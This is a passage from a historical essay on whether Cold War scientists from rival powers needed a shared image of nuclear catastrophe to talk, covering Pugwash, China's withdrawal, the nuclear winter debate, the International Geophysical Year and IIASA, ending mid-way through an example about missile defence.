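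Soviet military doctrine was changing at about the same time, but in response to a different fear. In the same issue of the *Bulletin*, the historian William Burr summarises a secret Pentagon history by Ernest May, John Steinbruner and Thomas Wolfe. They concluded that Soviet doctrine had ignored or played down nuclear weapons until the mid-1950s, stressing factors such as national morale instead, and then came to treat a pre-emptive nuclear attack as the main danger. This is partly inference, because they had no access to Soviet archives. If they were right, Soviet generals mainly pictured bombs arriving without warning. A country can prepare for that with ready forces and missiles of its own, but these are no help against radioactive dust that circles the Earth.

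The physicists kept returning to the dust. Early in 1957 Kurchatov suggested that Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, write about radiation from so-called clean bombs. Sakharov estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere might claim up to 10,000 victims, spread over several thousand years. At that rate a single test the size of Bravo would cost:

15 × 10,000 = 150,000 victims

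Sakharov published the estimate in a scientific journal in July 1958. He also wrote a popular version, which Khrushchev personally approved and Soviet journals distributed abroad in the major languages. The leadership had stopped the physicists' warning in 1954, but Khrushchev had announced a unilateral halt to testing in March 1958, so Sakharov's argument now suited him.

### Mao and the other half of mankind

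In November 1957, four months after the first Pugwash conference, Mao Zedong spoke to the leaders of the world's communist parties in Moscow. He recalled an argument with a foreign statesman, evidently Jawaharlal Nehru of India, who believed that an atomic war would annihilate mankind. Mao had answered that at worst half of mankind would die, but imperialism would be gone and the whole world would become socialist. He expected the world's population, then about 2.7 billion, to return to that level after some years. The Chinese government itself published the passage in 1963, while answering Soviet accusations.

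Mao's image of a nuclear war that kills 1.35 billion people is concrete enough, but it lacks the last element of a shared image because he described an outcome that his own side could count as a victory. This view was not peculiarly Chinese, since Khrushchev had told Soviet deputies much the same thing less than three years earlier, though without the figures.

Mao also had a reason to sound unafraid, whatever he believed. China had no atomic bomb until 1964, and American officials had hinted more than once that they might use theirs against it. The Soviet decree of 1955 rested on the same reasoning, that people who dread the bomb are easier to blackmail. So the speech is good evidence of what Mao wanted his allies and enemies to think, but weaker evidence of what he expected from a war, and weaker still of what Chinese physicists expected.

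### Why China left Pugwash

The historian Gordon Barrett, who wrote the main work on those physicists, finds that Party officials directed nearly everything they did abroad. In 1955 Russell and Joliot-Curie each wrote to Li Siguang, a prominent Chinese geologist, about the Manifesto. Wu (2023) recounts in a review of Barrett's *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy* that the letters reached the office of Premier Zhou Enlai. Foreign Ministry officials held meetings and drafted replies in Li's name, but nobody sent one. Li was ill and took no part in the discussions. The lack of a Chinese signature on the Manifesto is therefore no evidence about Li's own view of nuclear war.

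The theoretical physicist Zhou Peiyuan had more freedom. At Pugwash in 1957 he talked to whomever he liked, without minders or translators, and made contact with Leo Szilard and the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant. But the premier had briefed him before he left, and what he learnt about the other scientists went into confidential reports to the Foreign Ministry. Barrett's article *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences* lists party officials' aims: to win over sympathetic foreigners and to display solidarity with the Soviet Union. In 1960 they also considered using Pugwash to open a back channel to the incoming Kennedy administration. The article does not list preventing a universal disaster among their aims.

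Zhou attended four conferences between 1957 and 1960, according to Barrett's chapter *Minding the Gap* (2020). Three of them took place after Mao's speech. China then stayed away for a quarter of a century. A different image of nuclear war does not easily explain this absence, because it should have kept Chinese scientists away from the start, or at least led them to leave after the speech.

The quarrel between China and the Soviet Union fits the dates much better. In 1959 Moscow broke a promise to supply a sample atomic bomb, and the next summer it recalled its technicians from China. A display of Sino-Soviet solidarity then no longer served a purpose. According to Ghosh's (2024) review of *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy*, the split led China to disavow Pugwash and, at first, to work more closely with the World Federation of Scientific Workers, a left-wing body. Tensions with the Soviet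 Union later made that work untenable too, and China organised its own symposia in Beijing in 1964 and 1966, until the Cultural Revolution ended them.

The Sino-Soviet split was not Chinese officials' only grievance. While Zhou was still attending Pugwash, they were already coming to believe that American imperialists had hijacked it. The split was also partly about nuclear war. In April 1960 a Chinese party journal rebuked Khrushchev's peaceful coexistence by promising that the victorious peoples would build a far higher civilisation on the ruins of imperialism. A different image of nuclear war may therefore have helped to drive China out indirectly, by souring relations between the two governments, but there is little sign that it made conversation impossible among the scientists.

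China had also left a scientific project that had nothing to do with catastrophe. *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy* (Barrett, 2022) describes its withdrawal in 1957 from the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide programme of research on the Earth. Chinese scientists had prepared for it at length, but the organisers could not find a formula that allowed both Beijing and Taiwan to take part. Since a political dispute was enough to make China leave that project, its dispute with the Soviet Union can explain why it left Pugwash, even if it had no distinct view of nuclear war.

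Informal contacts, centred on Zhou and the British chemist Dorothy Hodgkin, outlasted official ones and helped to bring China formally back in 1985. By then Mao had been dead for nine years, China had had its own bomb for two decades, and its relations with both superpowers had improved. Because so much had changed, China's return can't show whether a change in its image of nuclear war mattered.

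### What the superpowers learned

The political scientist Joseph Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, asked whether the superpowers' governments, as distinct from their scientists, had come to know the same things about nuclear weapons. Most scholars explained superpower relations by power and interest alone. Nye thought that this left out learning. He found no overall regime, meaning a set of rules and expectations that states accept, governing the whole rivalry. But he did find partial regimes, and different degrees of learning in five areas:

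- **Destructive power:** what the weapons would do, and hence whether a nuclear war could serve any political purpose.
- **Control:** the danger of a war by accident or misunderstanding, which lay behind the hot line of 1963.
- **Proliferation:** the danger of more states getting the bomb. Both superpowers had spread nuclear technology in the 1950s, and both later backed the NPT.
- **Stability of the arms race:** the idea that some weapons provoke the other side to build more, which supported the 1972 limits on missile defences.
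- **Structure of deterrent forces:** how to build and base weapons so that they survive a first strike.

Only the first of these is about an image of catastrophe. The rest concern how a war might start or an arms race might speed up, which people can understand without picturing the destruction. Some of the learning did not involve talking. Nye reports that the US Air Force decided it could safely keep missiles on trains in garrison after watching the Soviets do so.

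Sceptics could reply that the two governments learned nothing in common and merely wanted the same things at the same time. Nye's answer depends on what he means by learning. His later article *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011) describes international learning as a slow process in which states find out something new, come to see their own interests differently, and change their policies as a result. States with parallel interests keep their existing goals, which happen to coincide. The 1987 article also distinguishes simple learning, in which a government finds better means to an old end, from complex learning, in which it reorders the ends themselves. Simple learning is easy to reconcile with parallel interests, so complex learning is the better test of the sceptics' view.

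By that standard, several famous agreements look doubtful. One of Moscow's main reasons for wanting the NPT was to keep the bomb out of West German hands, a long-standing Soviet goal. May, Steinbruner and Wolfe thought that each side had made its basic decisions about missile forces alone by 1965, and that the first strategic arms talks largely ratified them. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the superpowers had competing ideas of stability and used them to advance competing aims, although the preamble to the 1991 START I treaty affirms that strategic stability is in both countries' interest. Even the American habit of not using nuclear weapons may have had mixed causes. Nye quotes the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who thought it might owe more to moral and public-relations worries in Washington than to fear of escalation.

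The strongest Soviet example of learning is probably from 1954 to 1956, when the leaders gave up a central doctrine about war after receiving new knowledge from their physicists. They also had other reasons to want calmer relations with the West, so learning may not fully explain the change. Not everyone drew the same lesson, either. Nye notes that in 1965 General Talenskii wrote that there was no more dangerous illusion than the idea that thermonuclear war could still serve politics. Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin warned that ruling out victory would lead to fatalism and passivity. Their disagreement repeated the one between Malenkov and Molotov ten years earlier. In 1986, Nye seems to have heard something similar from American officers at Offutt Air Force Base, the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces, so the West did not have a single image of nuclear war either.

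### Agreement in private, disagreement in public

On 24 June 1957, thirteen days before the Pugwash conference opened, Mikoyan boasted to the Central Committee that Soviet missile threats had decided the fate of Egypt in the Suez crisis. The Soviet government then let three academicians help write a statement calling nuclear war a universal disaster. These actions are compatible, because missile threats work only on people who fear missiles, and a government can share that fear and still exploit it.

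Scientists lived with a similar tension. In 1958 Sakharov estimated up to 10,000 victims per megaton, but he went on designing bombs. In October 1961 the Soviet Union tested a 50-megaton bomb he had helped build, which by his estimate could eventually claim 500,000 victims. Sharing an image of catastrophe with Western colleagues did not stop Soviet physicists from working for their state, and many American physicists also kept working for theirs.

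Soviet scientists could agree with Western colleagues for years while their governments contradicted each other in public. There is good evidence that the agreement was real, because Kurchatov and his co-authors described nuclear war in the same terms when that view was still heresy, before anyone at a conference had asked them to. The Chinese evidence is less clear. Western scientists thought they were writing privately to Chinese colleagues, but Ghosh notes that the replies were usually the work of several officials and institutions, sometimes including the premier. Wu finds the Chinese scientists' own motives largely a mystery, and it is unclear whether Zhou Peiyuan feared nuclear war as much as Rotblat did or was acting as a skilled diplomat.

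Western participants' governments were suspicious of them too. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) note in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* that some critics described scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. By the 1960s, however, heads of state were sending messages of support for the opening of each annual conference.

Scientists could not keep meeting once a government had decided against it. Beijing ended Chinese attendance after 1960, and it did not need to change physicists' views on fallout to do so. Scientists could, however, begin talks before their governments agreed on anything. When the American physicist Wolfgang Panofsky set out to start an arms-control dialogue with Chinese scientists, modeled on his committee's talks with Soviet scientists in the 1980s, China had not yet joined any international nuclear arms control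 agreement, according to *Controlled Exchanges* (2019).

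## Did nuclear winter start new talks or strengthen existing ones?

Panofsky's committee at the US National Academy of Sciences began meeting a group from the Soviet Academy in June 1981. The American paper that made nuclear winter famous came out in December 1983. By then Soviet and American scientists were also talking at Pugwash, in a physicians' movement and through a new committee in Moscow, so nuclear winter can't have started the dialogues of the early 1980s. It gave them a disaster that existed only in calculations and that experts disputed from the start. That makes it the best nuclear case for testing whether an image of catastrophe needs a real event behind it.

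### Who was already talking

The academy talks influenced Soviet policy before the public heard of nuclear winter. The American physicist Frank von Hippel recalled in *Arms Control Physics* (1989) that Richard Garwin of IBM and others discussed a ban on antisatellite weapons with the Soviet group early in 1983. These discussions helped persuade the Soviet government to stop testing such weapons that August.

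The physicians instead described the disaster in as much detail as they could. Two cardiologists, Bernard Lown of Harvard and Yevgeny Chazov of Moscow, founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) in 1980. Its members kept to medicine and avoided the disputes over Afghanistan, human rights and who had more missiles. They worked out how many people in a bombed city would have burns or radiation sickness, and how few doctors and hospital beds would remain to treat them. They argued that doctors had a duty to help prevent nuclear war because medicine could do almost nothing after one.

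In June 1982 three American and three Soviet physicians discussed all this for an hour on Soviet national television. The official message to Soviet citizens was usually more hopeful. A year earlier a Moscow publisher had issued a manual for civil-defence firefighters, one of several that Goure (1985) cites in *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis*, a study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency. The doctors had been meeting for about eighteen months before the broadcast, so in this case the dialogue came first and then spread the image of catastrophe. There is no good measure of how many viewers the broadcast convinced.

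Velikhov's committee grew out of an argument about missile defence. On 23 March 1983 Reagan called on American scientists to build defences that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", a plan soon known as Star Wars. The plan puzzled Soviet physicists, because their American colleagues had convinced them in the late 1960s that such defences were futile, in conversations that helped bring about the 1972 treaty on missile defence. Yevgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy, set up the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat, whose members wrote to ask whether the Americans had changed their minds. The Federation of American Scientists replied that it had not, according to its chairman at the time, von Hippel, in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013).

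Velikhov told von Hippel that he wanted to educate a new generation of Soviet scientists, including himself, about arms control, and to reopen the old debate about missile defence with the roles reversed. The Federation had joined a partial boycott of Soviet science, mainly over the treatment of Andrei Sakharov, whom the Politburo had exiled to Gorky. But the missile defence debate was reason enough for it to accept Velikhov's invitation, and it sent a party to the Soviet Union in November.

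Soviet documents from that spring support this account. In April, more than 200 academicians signed an appeal against Reagan's plan that did not mention the climate. In May, over 500 Soviet scientists attended the Moscow conference that elected Velikhov chairman of the new committee. According to Goure, only one paper there dealt specifically with the climate after a nuclear war. The conference's closing appeal did not refer to the subject directly.

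### How burning cities could cool the Earth

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated in the Swedish journal *Ambio* that smoke from forest and oil fires after a nuclear war would darken much of the Northern Hemisphere for weeks. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan were then studying the dust that nuclear explosions would raise, using what scientists had learned from dust storms on Mars. They added smoke to their calculations and published the result in *Science* on 23 December 1983, in a paper nicknamed TTAPS after their initials.

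The nuclear winter argument is that warheads would set cities alight, and burning oil, plastics and timber would give off black smoke. The heat of the fires would carry some of the smoke so high that rain would take weeks or months to wash it out. The smoke would absorb sunlight, warming the air around it and leaving little light for the ground below. The ground would keep losing heat to space, so it would cool. With warm air above cold air, less air would rise from the surface, so less rain would form and the smoke would last longer.

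How dark it gets depends on the smoke's optical depth, written τ. If the sun is overhead and the cloud only absorbs light, then

share of sunlight reaching the ground = e^(−τ)

A cloud with an optical depth of 1 lets through 37 percent of the light, and one with an optical depth of 3 lets through 5 percent.

The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment that is now public, summarises the TTAPS baseline scenario. The two sides explode 10,400 warheads with a total yield of 5,000 megatons, a fifth of it on cities and industry. This puts 225 million tonnes of smoke into the atmosphere. Sunlight in the northern middle latitudes falls by more than 95 percent for over a week. Temperatures on land fall by up to 30 °C, from a yearly average of about 13 °C:

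13 − 30 = −17 °C

They stay below freezing for about three months.

The targets mattered more than the number of megatons. In a modeled war of 3,000 megatons that spared the cities, the cooling was milder. An attack on cities with 1,000 warheads of 0.1 megatons each, or 100 megatons in total, still caused severe cooling, though this case also used different assumptions about the smoke. Sagan suggested a rough threshold for nuclear winter of 500 to 2,000 warheads. If he was right, a country that destroyed all its enemy's missiles in a surprise attack could starve even if it suffered no retaliation. Like the fallout in the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, nuclear winter would be a disaster for every side.

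Getting this far required a heavily simplified model. Its only dimension was altitude, so a single column of air stood for the whole world. It had no seasons and no winds to bring in warmth from the oceans, and the smoke appeared everywhere at once in an even layer. Nobody knew how much smoke there would be. The CIA thought the amount might vary by a factor of ten or more, and that reasonable assumptions about the particles could give an optical depth anywhere from 0.02 to 3. By the formula above, the loss of sunlight could then be anywhere from 2 to 95 percent.

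### A Soviet model with American parts

Vladimir Aleksandrov, a mathematician at the Soviet Academy's Computing Centre, attended a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983 where the TTAPS group showed its draft to other scientists. By August, he and Georgi Stenchikov had a Soviet study ready in English for a conference in Sicily. The CIA considered this speed highly unusual for Soviet science. Aleksandrov could work this quickly because he had already obtained two versions of an American climate model on visits to the United States under exchange agreements signed in 1972.

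Aleksandrov and Stenchikov added the two dimensions that TTAPS lacked. Their model divided the globe into boxes of 12 degrees of latitude by 15 degrees of longitude, with two layers of air, and sea temperature could change. Simulating one year took 40 hours on their BESM-6 computer and would have taken about eight minutes on an American Cray-1. Aleksandrov told Goure that his team had about 20 mathematicians and computer scientists and no meteorologists.

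Aleksandrov and Stenchikov calculated that temperatures would fall by about 40 °C over the United States. This was more than in TTAPS, although a model with oceans should have given a smaller drop. The difference was partly due to their mistakenly treating the TTAPS figures for optical depth as if they covered only absorbed light. The figures also included light scattered by dust, which may still reach the ground, so the mistake overstated absorption about threefold. Goure (1986), in *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986*, cites an American estimate that this was equivalent to assuming about 1,000 million tonnes of smoke instead of 225 million.

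Stenchikov and an East German colleague corrected the mistake in 1985, reducing the optical depth of the smoke from 7 to 2.2. In the simple formula, this raises the share of sunlight that gets through from 0.1 percent to 11 percent. They published the correction in English, and other Soviet writers on nuclear winter ignored it.

Sagan thanked his Soviet colleagues for organising "independent confirmation" of the danger, and Soviet spokesmen used the same phrase. This was too generous, because the Soviet team took its war scenario and smoke estimates from Western papers, so its results could not show whether a real war would produce that much smoke. The Soviet work was a useful test of whether the cooling would still occur in a model with continents and an ocean, but the mistake about absorption spoiled much of that test too. Similarly, at the Moscow conference in May 1983, the president of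 the Soviet Academy of Medical Sciences had said that Joseph Rotblat's projections confirmed the Soviet medical estimate of more than two billion dead, although both had started from the same scenario.

Soviet scientists could model nuclear winter themselves only because they had been visiting American laboratories for years under agreements on ordinary climate research. In this case, the shared image of catastrophe came largely from existing contacts.

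### The satellite link and the Senate forum

The TTAPS group presented its findings to the public in Washington on 31 October and 1 November 1983. On the second day, a satellite link connected the American scientists to a group in Moscow led by Velikhov. The two sides agreed on the main point but differed on details. Yuri Izrael, the head of the Soviet weather service, expected gases from the fires to cause a dangerous warming after the cold. Kirill Kondratyev, extrapolating from the nuclear tests of the early 1960s, thought nitrogen dioxide alone might cool the Earth by 9.5 °C.

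Sagan then asked for three things only the Soviet side could supply: measurements of particles from its old atmospheric tests, data on smoke from its great forest fires, and the kinds of nuclear war it considered likely. After what one witness called "a tense pause", Izrael answered that the discussion should continue and that he had questions too. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet space research institute, was more forthcoming and suggested that test data might be used in joint work. By mid-1986, according to Goure, no data had arrived. The two sides could share an image of catastrophe without giving up any secrets, and the Soviet scientists probably had no authority to give them up.

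On 8 December Velikhov, Aleksandrov and two colleagues spoke in Washington at a forum on nuclear winter that Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield organised. Velikhov told the senators that 100 megatons could be enough to cause one, but did not add that this assumed an attack designed to burn cities. Only one of the four, the physicist Sergei Kapitsa, asked how far to trust the results. He said nobody could run the experiment, but scientists could compare the models with volcanic eruptions and with each other.

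The forum was a new meeting prompted by nuclear winter, and more followed, including a technical exchange in Moscow in August 1984 and a Soviet–American working group in January 1985. These meetings mostly used existing channels. *An appreciation*, an obituary of Velikhov by von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), reports that the Federation's director delivered Kennedy's invitation to him. Velikhov used the trip to visit the Federation's office and Princeton, where he and his hosts could continue talking about missile defence.

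The image of nuclear winter made cooperation harder in one respect. Some Soviet scientists were interested in joint fire experiments, which might have settled how much smoke a burning city produces and might have shown that the danger was smaller than predicted. The CIA reported that higher authorities in Moscow had apparently vetoed the idea. It expected no joint research, because the official Soviet position was that scientists had already proved nuclear winter.

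The meetings also led to friendships, which drew suspicion. Michael MacCracken, a climate scientist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, hosted Aleksandrov at his home and took him to his son's school to read Pushkin. When MacCracken gave a brunch for him, a local newspaper reported a "secret talk" with clergymen. Three months later, in Moscow, Aleksandrov introduced MacCracken to an "Uncle Yuri", presumably from the KGB, who wanted to hear about the brunch, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A Scientific Thaw During the Cold War* (2016). In March 1985 Aleksandrov disappeared in Madrid after speaking at a disarmament meeting, and nobody has established what happened to him. The next year the Reagan administration tried to restrict Soviet access to American supercomputers.

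### Did it influence Gorbachev?

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, recalled in a Salon interview that Russian and American models had shown a nuclear winter "extremely destructive to all life on Earth", and that this knowledge was "a great stimulus to us" (*Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia*, 2000). He was as well placed as anyone to know. But he was speaking some fifteen years later as the head of an environmental organisation, and the interviewer had asked him to compare disarmament with protecting the environment, two subjects that nuclear winter connects. He also named no decision that would have been different without it.

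Reagan also mentioned nuclear winter. In a February 1985 clip included in a Retro Report documentary, he said that many reputable scientists expected a nuclear war to have no victor because it would "wipe out the Earth as we know it". He had said in April 1982, before the *Ambio* paper appeared, that nobody could win a nuclear war, so nuclear winter probably gave him another argument for something he already believed. The climate scientist Alan Robock goes further in Physics Today (2026), writing that the findings helped to motivate both leaders. Robock was in the audience in Washington in 1983 and has spent much of his career on the subject, so he is well informed but hardly neutral.

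Von Hippel's accounts are more specific, and nuclear winter has only a small part in them. In his view the committee's studies did more to spread scientific concern about nuclear winter internationally than to explain the phenomenon. He traces its influence on Gorbachev mainly to other work:

- **Missile defence:** the committee argued that the Soviet Union could defeat Star Wars cheaply with countermeasures and need not build a copy. Gorbachev adopted this "asymmetric response".
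- **Nuclear tests:** in 1986 Velikhov helped to arrange for American seismologists to set up instruments near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, which showed that Moscow would accept monitoring on its own soil.
- **Missile cuts:** Velikhov, Sagdeev and, after his release, Sakharov urged Gorbachev to stop making deep cuts conditional on limits to Star Wars. He agreed in 1987, and the INF Treaty followed that December.

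A person could follow these technical arguments without picturing a frozen Earth. They reached Gorbachev because Velikhov knew him personally. When the Politburo objected to the seismologists, Gorbachev asked Velikhov whether the project should go ahead. By Velikhov's account, which von Hippel repeats, he replied, "Sorry boss, they are already here!"

Von Hippel saw much of this at first hand, but he did not witness the Politburo's deliberations. In an interview, Kurokawa and von Hippel (2021), *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3*, he says that in 1983 and 1984 he and his colleagues had never heard of Gorbachev and did not know that Velikhov was advising him. He also had reason to be generous, since he was writing about friends and a cause they shared, so it is more telling that he credits nuclear winter with no particular decision. However, the effects of fear are harder to trace than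 those of a seismometer, and Gorbachev may have listened to Velikhov more readily because he was afraid of nuclear war. In the documentary, von Hippel accepts Gorbachev's statement that nuclear winter increased his concern.

### What American intelligence could see

In December 1984 the CIA, with help from two other intelligence agencies, finished its assessment of what Soviet leaders thought of nuclear winter and how far they were using it as propaganda. The analysts found that the Soviet research came almost entirely from American ideas, data and models. Soviet scientists privately told Western colleagues that they had made errors and that great uncertainties remained, but in public they said nuclear winter was certain and severe. Aleksandrov told foreign readers in April 1984 that a nuclear war "of any dimensions" would end the human race or reduce it to below a prehistoric level.

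These findings are probably accurate, because Western scientists who took nuclear winter seriously said much the same. Turco called the Soviet model "a very weak piece of work". Some Soviet scientists were also unhappy. Kondratyev suggested that Aleksandrov's group had gone far beyond what its limited work could justify.

The CIA had weaker evidence about what Soviet leaders believed. It said in its summary that what Soviet officials said differed widely from what they believed, but in its note on sources it said that the leaders' private views were unknown. Its sources were mostly Western scientists, diplomats and foreign media, plus one Soviet defector. Velikhov claimed to have briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and the former chief of the general staff. From this the analysts inferred that Soviet leaders had essentially the same scientific understanding as American ones,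 and probably expected a war to bring cold and darkness to some regions without ending life on Earth. If the analysts were right, the two governments already shared an image of nuclear winter that was more moderate than the one Aleksandrov was presenting abroad.

The analysts expected that nuclear winter alone would not change Soviet weapons policy. Gorbachev came to power three months after their assessment, so it is poor evidence about his motives.

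Leon Goure worked almost entirely from published Soviet texts, so he could trace what scientists had borrowed but could not easily tell what they feared. His sponsor, the Defense Nuclear Agency, also had reason to be wary of a hypothesis that made large nuclear attacks look suicidal. But comparing texts did reveal a difference between the English and Russian versions of the physicist Lev Feoktistov's remarks at the Moscow conference in May 1983. In the English version, he said American bombs could burn down all the forests in the Soviet Union. In the Russian version, he said they could burn 10 million square kilometres of forest, without saying where. Soviet editors still seem to have been more willing to frighten foreigners than their own citizens, thirty years after the leadership had stopped Kurchatov's article.

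Goure also asked Velikhov why Soviet scientists did not provide their own data. Velikhov answered, "we use your data, we just interpret it our way." This may have been propaganda, since the Party secretary Boris Ponomarev had told the conference that scientists had a duty to show the dangers of "limited" nuclear war. But the concern may also have been real, because a scientist can believe in a danger and still exaggerate it on instructions.

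The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *The Kremlin's pipe dream*, part of its report for 2025, makes the more sweeping claim that the nuclear winter debate began as a KGB operation to keep American missiles out of Europe. It offers no evidence, and the known order of events counts against the claim. Crutzen, Birks and the TTAPS group did their work first, and the Soviet scientists copied it. In 1984 the CIA, which would have been delighted to find a Soviet origin, concluded that the ideas had come from the United States. The separate Estonian claim that Russia is now trying to revive the fear for its own purposes may well be true.

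### From winter to autumn

Better models soon predicted less cooling. Simulations that included the oceans showed temperatures falling by around 10 °C, and critics pointed out that rain might remove much of the smoke within two weeks. In December 1986 Starley Thompson, an American atmospheric scientist, said on television that nothing in the new simulations led him to believe that human extinction was a real possibility. Reporters began to describe a severe but survivable "nuclear autumn", or "nuclear fall". It would still have ruined harvests, and MacCracken thought the revision concerned how intense the effect would be, not whether it was real. But Retro Report quotes von Hippel as saying that much of the public decided the whole thing was an exaggeration and stopped worrying.

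The scientists' talks do not seem to have suffered. In May 1986, while the estimates were coming down, Velikhov and von Hippel held the workshop that led to the seismologists' trip to Kazakhstan. In February 1987, two months after Thompson's remarks, Velikhov brought Western and Soviet scientists together in Moscow, where they agreed to found a joint journal and a five-year research project on arms reductions. In 1989 American and Soviet scientists tested their radiation detectors on a Soviet cruiser carrying a live nuclear warhead. Gorbachev's rise explains most of this growth, so the dates can't show that the weaker image made no difference. They do show that the scientists still had plenty to discuss without the most frightening version of the disaster.

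The scientists' ease with one another also helped. In April 1986 von Hippel went with a group of Western parliamentarians to see the Soviet foreign minister, who served them tea and cookies and replied politely. He then took them to Velikhov, who began by asking whether they had any good ideas. As they drove away, one of the parliamentarians said in wonder, "You scientists can talk to each other!"

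The public may have depended more on a vivid image than the scientists did. When Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests in 1985, people in the West responded far more weakly than they had to the moratorium of 1958–61. Von Hippel suggests this was because testing had since moved underground, effectively ending the fallout that had once frightened them.

So a disaster that existed only in models, and whose severity specialists disputed, could serve as common ground for scientists from rival powers. It helped that they agreed on the direction of the effect, could argue about its size as an ordinary technical question, and knew of some precedent for the disaster. Everyone knew that atomic bombs set cities on fire, and Kapitsa liked to point to Byron's poem "Darkness", from the summer of 1816, when dust from an Indonesian volcano had spoilt harvests across the Northern Hemisphere. Nuclear winter is weaker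 evidence that a model could bring strangers together, because it extended an image both sides already had and reached people who were already in contact.

The size of the effect is still in dispute. The US National Academies published a study of the environmental effects of nuclear war in 2025, their first full one in forty years, and a United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist who worked on the American study, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in May 2026 that it had made her realise how much depends on two old questions, which are how much there is to burn where a bomb goes off and how high the smoke rises. Real fires have helped with the second question. Smoke from the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 absorbed sunlight, warmed the air around it and climbed to about 35 kilometres, as the theory predicts. But those fires put only about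 0.9 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, including about 22,500 tonnes (2.5 percent) of black soot, which absorbs the most light. Modellers of an all-out war between the United States and Russia have assumed as much as 150 million tonnes of soot, while others now study wars that would produce 10 to 25 million.

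## Have scientists held such talks without a shared image of catastrophe?

The International Geophysical Year began on 1 July 1957, six days before the first Pugwash conference opened. Scientists in 67 countries took part in this eighteen-month study of the Earth, its atmosphere and its interactions with the Sun, according to NASA's *65 Years Ago*. Soviet and Western scientists had been meeting about it since 1954, and its organisers did not present it as a way to prevent a disaster. This suggests that scientists from rival powers can start meeting without a shared image of catastrophe.

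### The Earth, traffic and hospitals

Korsmo (2007), in *The Genesis of the International Geophysical Year*, traces the project to a dinner in Maryland on 5 April 1950. Two of the guests, the British geophysicist Sydney Chapman and the American radio engineer Lloyd Berkner, decided it was time for another "polar year", an international campaign of measurements like those of 1882–83 and 1932–33. Chapman pointed out that the Sun would be at its most active in 1957–58. The project soon grew to cover the whole planet, which no country could measure alone.

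The participants also had military interests. The US Navy expected the decisive fighting of a future war to take place where Soviet ships entered the Atlantic, so it wanted data on sea ice. The armed forces also wanted radio links that would keep working during solar storms. Berkner, who advised the State Department on secret psychological warfare, favoured using international meetings to find out what Eastern scientists knew. None of these reasons for meeting a rival involves a disaster that both sides want to avoid.

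The organisers invited the Soviet Union in 1953 and waited eighteen months for it to accept. In Rome in the autumn of 1954, Soviet scientists listened in silence while the meeting approved an American plan to launch satellites. A year later, in Brussels, they offered 15 of the 48 research ships but said nothing about rockets. One Soviet delegate there seemed to speak no English, but when an American physicist thanked him for the invitation to an embassy reception, he replied in perfect English, "I am glad you could come", and walked away.

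The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, while the working group on satellites was meeting in Washington. The two sides never agreed on how much satellite data to exchange, but they set up data centres open to researchers from any country. The truce over territorial claims in Antarctica provided a framework for the Antarctic Treaty. Several of the committees that grew out of the project outlasted it.

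The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) is a better counterexample, because its researchers worked on practical problems that both sides had at home. In 1966 President Johnson's advisers proposed an institute where people from East and West would study pollution, traffic congestion, health care and the management of large enterprises. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald 1998) recounts that American officials privately hoped such contacts would soften Soviet rule. The Soviet government wanted to learn Western methods of forecasting and management and to raise East Germany's international standing. The negotiators agreed very early to leave out strategic topics.

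The chief negotiators were McGeorge Bundy, a former White House adviser, and Jermen Gvishiani, son-in-law of the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin. In June 1968 the Soviet, Polish and East German delegates stayed away from a planning meeting in England because of tensions over Berlin. Two months later Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia, yet Gvishiani met his Western counterparts again in October. Twelve national organisations founded the institute in 1972, and it opened in Laxenburg, near Vienna, with a Soviet chairman and an American director. It survived seven years in the 1980s without White House support.

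McDonald thinks the founders needed both the promise of good research and the political appeal of a bridge between the blocs. He says some recruits liked the idea of helping to save the planet, but interesting research was the main attraction. In an early success, the ecology group worked on outbreaks of the spruce budworm, an insect that eats North American forests.

A defender of the claim can reply that the image of nuclear war was in the background all along. The White House memorandum that launched the policy of building bridges gives this reply some support, since it was mainly about nuclear planning. But if a general fear of nuclear war is enough, every meeting of Soviet and American scientists after 1949 meets the condition, and no Cold War case could refute the claim. An older case avoids this problem. French and German scientists helped plan the polar year of 1882–83 at conferences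 that began in 1879, eight years after their countries had fought a war, and neither side had an image of a weapon that could destroy them both.

So scientists from rival powers can start meeting, and keep meeting, without a shared image of catastrophe. Studying the spruce budworm didn't require anyone to give up a weapon, but scientists may still need such an image to discuss a danger, especially one that they could reduce only by giving up something valuable.

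### Missile defence, or how one image led to two conclusions

In the 1960s American and Soviet scientists at Pugwash both feared nuclear war, but they disagreed about whether anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles, made it more likely. The Americans had to explain why ABMs might not make everyone safer, although most people would expect a defence against nuclear weapons to do so. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* divides their argument into two parts.

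Missile defence can fuel an arms race. If a country builds a defence that can stop 200 missiles, its rival can restore the balance by building 200 more, which will probably cost less than the defence did. Both countries then have more weapons and neither is safer.

The other part concerns a crisis, and a simple example with invented numbers shows how it works. Two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 85 percent of the other's. The victim could then fire back with

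1,000 × 0.15 = 150 missiles

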